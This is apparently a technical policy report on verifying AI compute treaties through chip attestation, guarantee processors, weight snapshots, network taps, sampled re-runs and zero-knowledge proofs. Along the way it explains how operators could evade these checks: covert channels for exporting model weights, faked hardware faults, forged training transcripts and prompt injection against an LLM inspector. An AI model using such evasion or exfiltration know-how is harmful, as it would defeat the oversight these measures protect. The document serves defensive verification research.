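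Confidential computing extends the check to more of the software. Its main tool is the confidential virtual machine, a software-defined computer. The server's processor encrypts and protects the machine's memory so that even the server's owner cannot read or alter it. *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs* (2025) notes that an H100 needs a server processor with this ability to work in confidential mode. The processor measures the software that starts the virtual machine. In the system described in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), the measurement covers the firmware, the core of the operating system and a small set of start-up files. At start-up, the machine sends a signed report of this measurement to obtain the key to its encrypted disk. Its later reports also contain the GPU's report, which links the GPU to the virtual machine.

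Confidential computing has recently become more useful for large jobs. In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne wrote that Nvidia's early-access version worked only within a single server, and that Nvidia had merely suggested it might encrypt the fast links between its newer Blackwell chips. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Blackwell systems now encrypt those links.

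| What inspectors want to know | GPU attestation | Confidential virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Which chip this is, and whether it is genuine | Yes | Yes |
| Which firmware and security settings it has | Yes | Yes |
| Which system software the server started with | No | Yes |
| Which data, weights and settings the program read later | No | Only if the measured software records them |
| What the operator wanted the result for | No | No |

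Even when the hash in an attestation report matches, an inspector may not know what the run is doing. Developers usually reuse one training program for many models, and the program reads its settings file, starting weights and training data after it starts. An inspector who has read every line of the program and received the correct hash still can't tell whether the run will stop just below the legal limit or continue past it, because the stopping point is in the settings file. If the operator has not disclosed the data, she also can't tell whether the model is learning to translate or to write malicious software. Confidential computing may leave her with even less to inspect, because its purpose is to hide the data from everyone outside the virtual machine.

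The report also describes the machine only at certain moments, so an operator could pass a check and then restart the server with other software. The system in *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* repeats the check about every 72 minutes. In that time, the inspector's hall could perform about 1.7 × 10^22 FLOP at 40% utilisation, so an operator would need about 58 such gaps to reach 10^24 FLOP. Baker and colleagues suggest several ways to close these gaps. For example, the verifier could send each machine an encrypted password at start-up, which the machine would keep only in working memory. A machine that could still return the password months later would not have been restarted in between. Randomly timed challenges would also help.

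### Workload certificates

Baker and colleagues go further and propose chips that sign a certificate for each job. The certificate could confirm that a particular model came from particular code and data, or that it produced a given text from a given prompt. Inspectors could then compare the hashes in the operator's declaration with those the hardware signed. A limited version already exists. According to Petrie and Aarne, the companies Mithril Security and EQTY Lab are working on such systems. In EQTY Lab's system, keys in the processor and the GPU sign a record of the initial software, and another key signs any code or data that arrives later.

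In Baker and colleagues' design, secure boot would ensure that every chip ran system software that enforced the rules. When loading a job, the operator would have to declare whether it was training or inference and where in memory the weights and data would be. The system software would then check this declaration against what the job did. In training, for example, the weights are involved when chips combine their results, and they are the main output of the run. If the declared weights played neither role, that would be suspicious. An operator could still disguise the real weights as something else, such as harmless-looking output, and Baker and colleagues list detecting this reliably as an unsolved problem.

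Inspectors then have to test whether the model and data follow the agreement, ideally without copying them. Confidential computing can do this in a way that resembles the narrow uranium detector at enrichment plants. Both sides examine a test program in advance. The operator supplies its encrypted model, the inspectors supply their encrypted questions, and the hardware lets only the agreed program read them. A program that outputs only a single "pass" or "fail" can leak little of the model. The UK's AI Security Institute has run confidential safety evaluations in a pilot with the AI company Anthropic and OpenMined, which develops privacy software. That pilot did not have to withstand a hostile government with full control of the hardware.

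The certificates could also all be true but omit the job that mattered. Petrie and Aarne point out that trusted environments make records harder to falsify but do not stop a developer from using other software that keeps none. Each chip could count the certificates it issues and store the count where only the system software can change it, so a missing certificate would leave a gap. Inspectors could also check whether the certificates account for all the chip-hours.

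Someone could also evade the certificates by connecting compliant chips to non-compliant ones, which could send unlogged instructions to the compliant chips. Baker and colleagues propose that each chip check that the others in its group run the same system software, then encrypt the links between them so that nobody can substitute another chip later.

### A separate processor for the checks

In these schemes, the same chip runs the computation and attests to it. Baker and colleagues see this as a serious weakness, because designers of fast chips often put performance ahead of security, and correcting a hardware flaw might mean replacing millions of chips. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose adding a second, simpler processor. The design, known as FlexHEG, comes from a series of reports commissioned by ARIA, a British government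 research funder.

FlexHEG would place a guarantee processor next to the AI chip to observe its work and sign statements about it. A secure enclosure around both would reveal tampering. In the strongest version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip would pass through the guarantee processor, so inspectors would not have to trust what happened inside the AI chip. The processor could recalculate random parts of the work to check the results. Petrie and Aarne estimate that it would need about 1/192 of the power of a Blackwell chip to check one of that chip's 192 main processing units. Because the processor would be small, its designers could publish the whole design for both states to examine.

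Petrie and Aarne show how such processors could count the FLOP behind a model that many chips had trained together:

1. The operator turns each chip off and on again, which clears its memory, and the guarantee processor starts a new count at zero under a new identification number.
2. Whenever a chip sends data to another, its guarantee processor attaches a list of all the counts it knows about.
3. The receiving processor merges that list with its own and keeps the higher figure for each identification number.

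Listing each chip's operations separately prevents double counting. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back, a single running total on chip A would reach 5,000. This counts A's operations twice, because B's total of 3,000 already includes them. The list would show 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B, which gives the correct total of 3,000. For a million chips, the list would take up about 30 megabytes. The operator could receive a signed certificate that the total was below the limit without revealing the exact figure.

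This method would help with reinforcement learning, where one hall can generate rollouts for a training run in another. The rollouts would arrive with a count of the operations used to produce them, so the model's total would include both halls' work. Petrie and Aarne note that the total might miss work whose results no chip sends on, such as failed attempts at generating reasoning. The count would also stop when results entered a hall that did not use FlexHEG.

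An operator could try to restart the FLOP count by saving a half-trained model, clearing the chips and loading the model again as if it were ordinary data. The system would therefore accept large amounts of outside data only if an auditor had examined it or its hash was old enough. Under a limit of 10^26 FLOP and a delay of three months, reaching 10^27 FLOP through repeated restarts would take at least 30 months.

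FlexHEG would still have to infer the purpose of a computation from its technical features. Petrie and colleagues explain that a device could not tell whether someone searching a computer system for security flaws meant to repair or exploit them.

Building the processor into new chips would also be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that such chips would displace older ones in frontier development 3.7 to 7.9 years after a manufacturer started work. A faster option would be to replace the network card that connects a server to the rest of the hall, since data already passes through it.

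The enclosure could surround one chip, a server, a rack or a whole data centre, in which case it is a facility seal. A larger enclosure is quicker to design because it does not have to fit a particular chip. But more parts inside it will fail and need repair, and one successful break-in gives access to more chips.

### Snapshots of the weights

In 2023, Shavit proposed a simpler log. At random moments during training, each chip's firmware would briefly pause the work and copy the part of the model's weights in the chip's memory to the operator's own storage. The chip would keep only a hash of the copy, in memory that nothing but the firmware could write to. The moments have to be random because an operator that knew the schedule could put harmless weights in memory just before each copy.

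Months later, an inspector could read the hash and ask for the matching weights. The operator would also have to hand over the training record showing how those weights were produced, and inspectors could check that record on computers that both sides trust. The weights alone would reveal little, because they are only a fragment of a model, but if the operator could not explain them, that would be evidence against the operator.

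Inspectors would not need to read every chip, because a large run uses many chips and they have to find only one of them. Shavit calculates the number as follows:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − (H ÷ (a × T × C)) × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ ÷ T)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and e is about 2.718. The table defines the other symbols and lists their values in Shavit's example of a run of about 10^25 FLOP.

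| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| s | Chips to inspect in each monitoring period | About 63 |
| p | Desired chance of catching the run | 0.9 |
| H | Size of run that counts as large | 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP |
| a | Operations one chip can perform in a day | 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP (an H100 at full speed) |
| T | Length of the training run | 365 days |
| C | Number of chips the prover owns | 100,000 |
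| f | Average snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| Tₘ | Length of a monitoring period | 30 days |

To finish the run in a year, the operator needs at least 314 of the 100,000 chips, so a randomly chosen chip has a 0.31% chance of being one of them. A chip that takes part for a month has a 95% chance of saving at least one snapshot. Multiplying these probabilities gives each inspection about a 0.3% chance of finding evidence. The chance that 771 inspections in a year all miss is 10%. Shavit therefore finds that inspectors who check 771 chips a year have a 90% chance of catching the run within 30 days of its end.

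The formula behind that figure guarantees detection only for runs of at least twice 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP. A snapshot from the first 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP of a run doesn't prove a violation, because the operator could have stopped there. To be equally sure of catching a run that just reaches 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to halve H, which would raise the number of inspections to about 1,540 a year.

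The operator gains little by changing its schedule. Shavit shows that stretching a run over more time and fewer chips lowers the chance of detection by less than 5%, because inspectors have more opportunities to sample those chips. Compressing the run makes it easier to catch. For the inspector's 10,000 chips and a limit of 10^24 FLOP, the formula gives about 760 inspections a year if the operator spreads the run thinly. If the operator used the whole hall for six days to reach 2 × 10^24 FLOP, about a quarter of the chips would save a snapshot in the second half of the run. Checking ten chips would give a 94% chance of finding such a snapshot. Unlike a random visit, this check can happen after the run has ended, because snapshots stay on the chip.

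The number of chips has risen sharply since Shavit wrote. Baker and colleagues cite about 500,000 H100s shipped in 2023 and an estimated 1.5 to 2 million in 2024, and the total stock is larger. For a run of fixed size, the number of inspections grows in proportion to the stock. A state with a million H100s would need about 7,700 a year, and one with two million about 15,400. Faster chips raise the number further, because fewer of them can complete the run. Shavit expects one inspector to check at least 1,000 chips a year, so 15,400 inspections would need about 16 inspectors. Checking 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA employed in 2021.

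The harder problems are in the firmware. Different programs keep their weights in different parts of memory, so the firmware has to identify which parts to copy. Many chips also run climate models or other scientific work that has no weights to record. Until firmware can reliably detect large-scale training, Shavit would exempt some chips from logging. An agreement would have to keep that group small, because 314 exempt H100s at full speed could complete his example training run in a year.

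### Distrust of the chipmaker

Attestation requires the verifier to trust whoever made the chip. Nvidia certifies its chips' keys, signs their firmware and supplies the approved values that a verifier checks the report against. American inspectors might accept this, but Chinese inspectors checking an American data centre would be relying on a company under American law. American inspectors would have the same doubts about chips from the Chinese company Huawei, which has also announced a form of confidential computing. A chipmaker working with its own government could sign firmware that reported everything as normal while skipping the logging.

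Even honest manufacturers make mistakes. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in confidential-computing and related security technologies from Intel and its rival AMD. Baker and colleagues suggest that the two sides could create the approved values together by simulating a correct start-up on hardware that both trust. Inspectors could also cut up a random sample of chips layer by layer and compare them with the published design. An open-source design would make this easier, and Shavit notes that several large chip designers had agreed to include Caliptra, an open-source security component, in their products.

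Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider how two blocs of countries could share the work of building trustworthy components. They could design a component together and make each other justify every choice. If they could not cooperate that closely, each could build its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and the device would lock if the two processors disagreed. Each bloc could make the enclosures that protect the other's chips, which would give both a reason to build them well. Swapping would not work for guarantee processors, because either bloc could plant a flaw that let it restrict the other's chips.

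Aarne and Petrie would also test finished devices, perhaps one in every thousand. If someone had compromised 1,000 devices, this would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one. The chance would fall to under 8% if only 79 were compromised, yet 79 H100s could be enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in a year at 40% utilisation. Aarne and Petrie would therefore also assign devices to customers at random, so that a state could not steer the compromised ones into its own data halls.

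### What the seal adds

Attackers with physical access to the hardware have defeated attestation, and Shavit notes that security specialists generally expect anyone with unlimited physical access to be able to do so. The prover has that access every day. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia did not claim in April 2025 that its confidential computing could resist sophisticated physical tampering.

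A facility seal prevents the prover from physically accessing the machines in secret. To attach a probe to a chip or replace its firmware by force, someone has to enter the hall and open a server, and the cameras and tamper-evident closures should record it. The seal does not stop the operator from loading new software remotely, but attestation would reveal this through changed measurements at the next challenge, as long as the change was in a part that the chip measures. In the conference talk *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, Aarne proposes combining seals and attestation for whole data centres, with tamper-evident cameras that outsiders can view. Petrie and colleagues likewise expect early versions of FlexHEG to rely heavily on locks, seals and cameras.

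A seal could let inspectors do much less by hand. Shavit wants them to examine sampled chips mainly because an operator with physical access could have falsified the logs. If the seal showed that nobody had opened a server, its chips could send their snapshot hashes remotely, and inspectors could concentrate on the servers that someone had opened.

The seal also helps establish where signed reports come from. A report identifies a chip but not its location, so an operator could forward a challenge to a compliant chip elsewhere. If inspectors know which 10,000 chips are in the hall, they can require a report from each one, and the operator would have to explain any chip that stopped responding. This would also help after a false alarm, when inspectors would otherwise have to recount the hall. Fresh reports from all 10,000 chips would quickly show that none was missing, although they could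 not rule out that someone had opened a server and copied its keys.

Neither measure would expose an attack through a software flaw, because such an attack leaves the hardware untouched and the measurements correct. Manufacturers can fix some flaws with new firmware, and inspectors could then reject reports from chips that had not installed it. Flaws built into the hardware usually remain until someone replaces the chip.

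Repairs are the other weak point, because they give technicians a legitimate reason to open servers. At the failure rate mentioned earlier, the inspector's hall would need about 45 chip replacements a year. If a technician could tamper with only one chip at each repair, the operator would need about 21 months to compromise the 79 chips needed for a year-long banned run. But a server often holds eight chips, and a technician who could reach all of them would need only ten repairs, which would take less than three months. Inspectors would therefore have to watch which parts the technician touches as well as record which part comes out.

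## Recording network traffic and re-running a sample of the work

Inspectors could record the traffic on the cables around a chip instead of relying on attestation, in which the chip reports on itself. When a customer sends a question to a language model, the question enters the hall through a cable and the answer leaves the same way. A copy of that traffic is evidence of what the chips computed, because inspectors can later give the same question to the same model on other machines and compare the answers.

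Re-running a sample of the recorded work could also expose chips that generate rollouts for a training run elsewhere, which power readings miss. Reinforcement learning keeps changing the model's weights, so a re-run on the approved model should give different answers from those on record.

### One request from cable to verdict

Cankaya's working draft follows a single inference request through such a system. Suppose a customer asks a model in the inspector's hall to translate a letter.

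1. The letter reaches the servers through an optical fibre fitted with a network tap, a device that copies the data passing through a cable without changing it. The translation leaves through the same fibre.
2. The tap calculates a hash of each small group of data packets. It has no information about where the letter begins or ends, because the fibre also carries file downloads, maintenance commands and other customers' requests.
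3. The tap sends the hashes to the verifier, and the operator receives an identical copy. Both sides store the hashes and note when they arrived.
4. The operator keeps the data itself. It also writes a manifest, a list of which hashes belong to which file or answer.
5. Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The operator has to load the matching data into an isolated computer cluster inside its own facility, together with the model and its settings.
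6. The cluster confirms that the data gives the recorded hashes, runs the model again and compares the result with the recorded translation. It then checks whether the agreement allows this model and this use.
7. The cluster releases only a verdict. If it finds nothing wrong, this can be simply a list of the hashes it checked.

The hashes stop the operator from changing the data afterwards. Claiming to have lost the data would not help the operator either, since Cankaya counts missing data as a failed check. An honest operator would need backups, because a broken drive would look the same as deliberate destruction of the data.

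Keeping the data lets inspectors examine old records with new software. If the agreement required operators to keep records for two years, an operator that disguised fraud as customer service in 2027 would also have to evade the screening software of 2029.

Much of a hall's traffic has nothing to do with customers' questions. Cankaya wants the cluster to be able to recalculate almost all of the servers' output from their input, but asks readers how practical that is. Nobody can recalculate a temperature reading, for example, so the agreement would have to limit how many such readings leave the hall.

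### A gateway that neither side has to trust

The operator may fear that the tap will send its customers' data to a rival state, and the verifier may fear that the operator has tampered with the tap. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a Secure Gateway Device that would work even if there were no processor that both sides trusted. It would sit just inside the point where the hall decrypts incoming traffic, so that the hashes cover readable data.

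The hashes leave the device through an optical splitter, which can be as simple as two glass fibres fused together so that light from one enters both. A splitter has no electronics to tamper with, and each side can examine it under a microscope. The operator uses its copy of the light to check every hash and would notice any extra data. It forwards the hashes to the verifier at regular intervals, to remove any message hidden in their timing. A second splitter lets the verifier confirm that the operator forwarded them unchanged.

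The operator could also hide messages in the traffic. Every packet has a header with addressing information, and the sender can freely choose some of the values in it. When a computer in the hall opens a connection to download a file, for instance, the operator can choose from about 28,000 port numbers, enough to hide about 15 bits. The gateway would overwrite such values with random numbers that the two sides generate together. Each side commits to a number by sending a hash of it. Both then reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them. Neither side can control the result, because each has to choose before it learns the other's number.

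The sides must also agree on how many packets each hash covers. If every packet held one token and had its own hash, the verifier could hash all of the roughly 200,000 tokens in a typical model's vocabulary and read the answers by matching hashes. Hashing 100 packets together makes this impractical, but larger groups make each check more work. With 150 one-token packets per hash, a 120-token answer would share a hash with the first 30 tokens of the next answer, so the operator would have to produce both.

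For a hall with 100,000 chips that each generate 2,000 tokens a second, the operator might have to store 1,260 petabytes of recorded traffic a year. The hard drives would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the hall's cost. The estimate is deliberately high because it assumes that each token leaves in its own message with about 200 bytes of formatting.

So far the gateway is only a design. A software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, whereas a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits. The components are less speculative, since according to Cankaya, the operator of the Frankfurt stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic.

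### Every cable has to pass a tap

The record is complete only if everything that enters or leaves the servers passes through the gateway. One unrecorded fibre running at 100 gigabits a second could carry a model with 100 billion one-byte weights out of the servers in eight seconds. Neither the hashes nor the re-runs would reveal the transfer, because the traffic on the other cables would still be genuine. The gateway's designers therefore assume that physical monitoring has closed every other route, and leave the details of that monitoring to others.

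The seal has to provide that containment. It also protects the taps, which someone could otherwise disconnect or bypass during a repair. Cankaya wants continuous monitoring of who enters the building, which devices they handle and how the taps are connected, and random inspections of the optical parts. According to the draft, tamper-evident closures are useful but not enough without cameras, sensors or guards, because neither side knows how skilled the other's technicians are.

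Signals can also leave without a network cable. An operator can encode data by varying a chip's activity, which changes the radio waves or sound it gives off, or the current in the power lines. A receiver outside can then decode the data. Shielding, filters on the power lines and deliberate radio noise would weaken such signals, but Cankaya considers keeping them below about a kilobit a second much more achievable than eliminating them. At one kilobit a second, sending out the model with 100 billion weights would take about 25 years, while sending a page of text would take about 16 seconds.

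### The isolated cluster

The cluster that checks the records has to read the operator's weights and its customers' messages. Shavit suggested running the checks on a group of chips that both sides trust, with no outside connection. Cankaya doubts rival states could agree on one. Arms-control researchers have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

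Cankaya's draft instead calls for at least three small clusters, all with different hardware and software: one that the operator trusts, one that the verifier trusts and one from a third party. They receive the same data, and a verdict is released only if their outputs match. If the verifier had programmed its cluster to smuggle out part of a model, that cluster's output would differ from the others and would not be released.

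Each cluster still needs fast AI chips, which are too complex for anyone to check fully, so a small, simple computer would control them. It would give the chips the inputs of a calculation but withhold the result that the operator had recorded, then itself compare their result with the recorded one. A compromised chip could not fake a match, because it would not have the recorded result.

The clusters need stricter isolation than the hall because even a few leaked bits could matter when the data includes weights and private messages. But they may fit into three racks, which would make them easier to guard. Releasing so little information has a nuclear precedent in a system called CIVET, which analysed radiation measurements from warheads and gave inspectors only a pass or a fail.

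Checking whether a use was legal is harder to automate than checking which model ran. The clusters could use a language model as an inspector, and Cankaya cites a protocol in which the model reads private files but can output only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". An operator could try to manipulate the model by planting instructions in the files, a technique called prompt injection.

### How many records to check

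Checking every record would take far too many chips, so the verifier re-runs a random sample. If a share *p* of the records is false and the verifier checks *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^n

| Records checked | Chance of catching a 1% false-report rate | Chance of catching a 0.1% false-report rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
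| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

The total number of records does not appear in the formula, so a sample of 3,000 gives the same assurance about a million records as about a billion. The size of the hall still matters if the agreement sets its limit in FLOP, because a run of a given size uses a smaller share of a larger hall's chip-hours. A run of 10^24 FLOP would use about 0.3% of the chip-hours of 100,000 chips over 90 days. If the operator covered those hours with false records, 1,000 checks would have a 96% chance of catching it. With a million chips, the share would be about 0.03%, and the verifier would need about 9,300 checks for a 95% chance.

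This calculation requires records that cover roughly equal amounts of chip time. Otherwise the operator could declare the stolen hours as one very large job among millions of small ones, and a random sample of records would almost certainly miss it. The verifier could prevent this by choosing chip-hours at random and asking for the record that covers each one. The formula also assumes that a re-run exposes every false record it tests. If it exposed only half of them, the verifier would need about twice as many checks.

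### Why an honest re-run can give a different answer

Chips round the result of each addition, so the order in which they add numbers affects the total. Suppose a chip keeps only three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then 100.8, which rounds to 101. Real chips keep more digits, but a language model performs billions of additions for each token, and their order depends on details such as how many requests the chip is handling at once. When two candidates for the next token are almost tied, a tiny difference in the totals can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the text may then change too.

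*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) cites an experiment in which the same prompt, run 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness, produced 80 different answers. In the paper's own method, the verifier gives the model the recorded answer and calculates, at each position, which token the model would have chosen next, so such differences don't accumulate. This is three to five times faster than generating the text, because the chips can process all positions at once.

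Models usually choose tokens partly at random, so the verifier also needs the operator's seed, the starting number from which the software derives its random numbers. For each possible token, the software calculates:

total = model's score + temperature × random number

It then picks the token with the highest total. The temperature setting controls how much chance affects the choice. With the same seed, the verifier gets the same random numbers and can measure how far the recorded token's total falls below the highest total. In tests of honest runs with three models of 8 to 30 billion weights, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly, so their shortfall was zero.

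Karvonen and colleagues then simulated various kinds of cheating. An operator could save money by secretly rounding the model's weights to four bits, and the method detected this almost perfectly within 300 tokens at a 1% false-alarm rate. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the verifier and the operator used different types of chip, the basic version missed the smallest changes to one model, such as a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

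A variant of the method needed only two tokens to detect the four-bit rounding. It compares compressed copies of activations, the values a model calculates internally as it processes text. But matching activations show only that the operator ran the text through the model. They would match even if a person had written the text.

A check that tolerates small differences also lets the operator smuggle data out. When the check would accept either of two nearly tied tokens, the operator can encode a secret message in the choice. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* estimates this hidden capacity at about 0.1 bits per token. If the chips in the inspector's hall each generated 2,000 tokens a second, the operator could send out two megabits a second, enough to export the model with 100 billion weights in under five days.

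Exact re-runs would close this channel. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that repeated runs on Nvidia chips matched to the last bit if they used the same type of chip, software, weights, division of the model between chips, and batch size, which is the number of requests the chips process together. Of these, only the batch size changes during normal service, so the operator would have to log one extra number per step. Some models with weights compressed to whole numbers did not match, because their software let parallel parts of the chip add their results in whatever order they finished.

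The verifier can reproduce the result on a different type of chip. Cankaya wrote a program for ordinary processors that imitates how several Nvidia chips round numbers. In one test on a model with four billion weights, it reproduced about 71 million intermediate values exactly. The program does not yet cover other manufacturers' chips or mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Most frontier models are of this type.

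Rounding can reveal hidden work. If the operator secretly added its own requests to a batch, the batch size would change, which can change the last digits of the other results. But some neighbouring batch sizes gave identical results, and batch size made no difference when the chips were reading prompts of more than about 4,000 tokens.

Checking a sample takes little compute. Re-running 3,200 requests of 6,000 tokens each, on a model that uses 100 billion weights per token, takes about 3.8 × 10^18 FLOP. One H100 running at 40% utilisation could do it in under three hours. Cankaya estimates that imitating the rounding in software would take about 30 server processors a full day.

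### Training transcripts and proof-of-learning

A training run is harder to check than a translated letter because it can last for months and every step builds on the one before. Shavit would check it using the training transcript, the same record used to explain the chips' weight snapshots. The transcript contains the settings and random seed, the training data in order of use, and checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights saved at regular intervals.

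The verifier would re-run only parts of the transcript. Jia and colleagues developed the basic method, called proof-of-learning, in 2021 to help developers prove that they had trained a model they claimed to own. The verifier starts from one checkpoint, repeats the training steps up to the next, and accepts the result if:

distance between the recorded and re-run weights < ε

The tolerance ε allows for rounding. If a transcript has 1,000 segments and the operator has faked 100 of them, a random sample of 30 segments to re-run has a 96% chance of including at least one fake.

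A verifier that re-runs a fake segment may still fail to recognise it as fake, and early versions of proof-of-learning were unreliable. Shavit cites later papers that showed how to get forged transcripts past the original check. The check accepts checkpoints that are merely close to what real training would have produced, and a forger can exploit that tolerance. A forger that can predict which segments the verifier will choose can also take extra care over those.

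A state would be a more capable forger than the ones Jia and colleagues had in mind. They considered someone who had obtained the data and the finished model but did not know how the developer had trained it. A state that had broken the rules would have the true transcript and would need to construct an innocent-looking one that ended with the same weights. It might be willing to use more computation for the forgery than for the original run.

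Shavit suggests requiring the operator to generate the starting weights from a short random seed, so that the verifier could confirm that they were random. The verifier could also require the operator to commit to its data and settings before training, when the operator would not yet know which weights a forgery had to match. Committing to the data in advance is difficult in reinforcement learning, because the model produces much of it during the run. Taps might help if the rollouts crossed a recorded cable before the chips trained on them. The verifier could also keep some of its tests secret, as the IAEA does. In 2023 Shavit considered a provably secure method an open problem.

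Exact re-runs would be a stronger fix, because the verifier could set the tolerance to zero. The forger would have to find data that produced exactly the recorded weights, which should be much harder than producing weights close to them. But Cankaya's experiments covered only inference, and some common training software adds up gradients in an unpredictable order, which can change the result. Alternatives with a fixed order exist, and Cankaya reports that frontier developers already prefer them because they make training more stable and easier to reproduce.

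### The cost of zero-knowledge proofs

Cryptography could eventually replace the isolated clusters. With a zero-knowledge proof, the operator could show that a model produced a particular answer without revealing the model's weights. The verifier would check the proof without handling the confidential data.

Making the proof takes far longer than running the model. zkLLM, a system published in 2024, took 803 seconds on one Nvidia A100 to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-weight model over 2,048 tokens. Without the proof, the same pass should take the chip less than half a second. A more general system from 2025 took 2,646 seconds per token for a seven-billion-weight model.

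Karvonen and colleagues apply the zkLLM figure to each token, so a 2,000-token answer would take about 18 days to prove, plus 23 days of preparation. Cankaya points out in the system draft that when the text already exists, a single pass covers all of it, so a whole request needs only one 13-minute proof. Cankaya's estimate is the better comparison for an audit, because the verifier is checking a recorded answer. It leaves out the preparation, but repeating that step for every request would only slightly more than double the total.

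Cankaya estimates that 28 A100s could prove 3,000 answers a day, which is fewer than 0.3% of the chips in the inspector's hall. Frontier models are much larger, and nobody has measured how much computation their proofs would take. In zkLLM's tests, the computation grew roughly with the square root of the model's size. At that rate, the same audit of a model 100 times larger would need 280 chips. If the computation grew in proportion to size instead, the audit would need 2,800 chips, more than a quarter of the hall.

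Rounding is another problem for zero-knowledge proofs. The proofs use whole numbers, while AI chips use floating-point arithmetic, so the proven answer may not exactly match the recorded one. No one has yet worked out how to reproduce a chip's rounding inside a proof, and doing so would require more computation. Most proof systems also reveal the model's architecture, such as its number of layers, which a developer may want to keep secret. Shavit concluded in 2023 that such cryptographic methods could not yet handle the largest training runs.

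### Deciding what a mismatch means

With a 1% false-alarm rate, about 30 of 3,000 honest records would fail their re-runs. If 0.1% of the records were false, the sample would contain about three of them, so roughly ten in every eleven alarms would be false. The verifier could test the flagged records again over more tokens, because rounding differences should average out over a longer text while the effects of a different model should add up.

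Exact re-runs would produce far fewer false alarms, but a mismatch could still have an innocent cause. Cosmic radiation may have flipped a bit in memory, the operator may have logged the wrong software version, or the cluster may have a fault. Cankaya wants both sides to test the system before they rely on it, so that they know which errors to expect. Any investigation should determine whether the cause was a technical fault or deliberate cheating, but the draft does not specify the steps.

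The pattern of mismatches could help identify their cause. A flipped bit should affect one record, whereas a wrong version number should affect every record from the last update until the operator corrects it. Mismatches on the same few thousand chips for several weeks would be harder to explain. But an operator could prepare for this by secretly building a copy of the verification system and practising until its cheating resembled ordinary faults.

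Cankaya warns against escalating a dispute on ambiguous evidence, citing the mistaken belief that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

The verifier could also cause faults on purpose. If it made its cluster disagree with the others, no verdict would come out, and the missing verdict could convey one bit of information. The two sides would therefore have to limit the number of faults. Twenty bits a year would reveal almost nothing about a model's weights, but they could answer 20 yes-or-no questions about how the developer built the model.

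### Hidden computation inside the hall

Taps at the edge of the hall record only what goes in or out, so a random sample of the recorded traffic can't include work that stays inside. According to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, these taps would stop an operator from secretly exporting the results of hidden work but would not directly prevent the work. Unless inspectors also wiped the chips' memory and drives, an operator that had loaded everything beforehand could train a banned model and keep it there, as in a hall with no outside connection, and every recorded request could still pass its re-run.

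The operator could also use the hidden model inside the hall and export only its conclusions. A hall with 200,000 chips would have about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day. The operator could fake failures at chosen points in customers' answers, and so send out about a kilobit a day without raising the failure rate above normal. At that rate, a 500-byte description of a security flaw in a rival's software would take about four days to leave the hall.

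Re-runs can limit hidden work indirectly, by confirming the declared jobs that compute accounting sets against the hall's chip-hours.

Taps inside the hall would give more direct evidence. For inference, Cankaya suggests recording the traffic into and out of each group of a few hundred chips, since a group that size can serve a model without constantly exchanging data with others. A group of 256 H100s at 40% utilisation would need about 113 days to reach 10^24 FLOP on its own. To finish a training run of that size sooner, the operator would have to send gradients between groups, and the taps would record them.

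A permitted training run also has to exchange gradients between thousands of chips. Verifiers would have to either put the whole run inside one boundary, where they could not observe its internal traffic, or record the fastest links in the hall. Cankaya expects that taps on those links could copy only random portions of the traffic. Engineers are still testing whether optical splitters work reliably at such speeds.

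## Restricting what the sealed hardware is able to do

Inspectors would have less traffic to record if distant groups of chips could not exchange gradients. Before sealing the hall, they could remove something that a banned run depends on, such as the fast cables between racks. The operator could not then start the run with new software alone, and would have to open a cabinet to put the cables back. The seal would limit what the chips can compute, as it does when a hall's power switches are sealed open, but the hall could still serve customers.

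Slow links obstruct a large training run because it has to combine gradients from thousands of chips. Memory wipes obstruct it because it has to keep the half-trained model in memory between steps, and compulsory filler work leaves it less free chip time.

### Fixed sets

A fixed set, or pod, is a group of chips that exchange data with each other at full speed but with everything else only slowly. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) called this approach relatively blunt, though more targeted than denying people AI chips altogether. One version, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* traces to a BIS request for comment, would keep communication outside an authorised pod below one gigabyte a second. The H100 already has the fast links inside the pod, but the enforced slow link to everything else does not yet exist.

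If pods cannot work together, a training run is limited by the number of chips in one pod rather than in the whole hall. Scher and Thiergart suggest pods of 128 H100s, enough to serve a large model efficiently. At 40% utilisation, one pod would need 226 days to reach 10^24 FLOP and 6.2 years to reach 10^25. The inspector's whole hall of 10,000 chips would need 2.9 and 29 days respectively.

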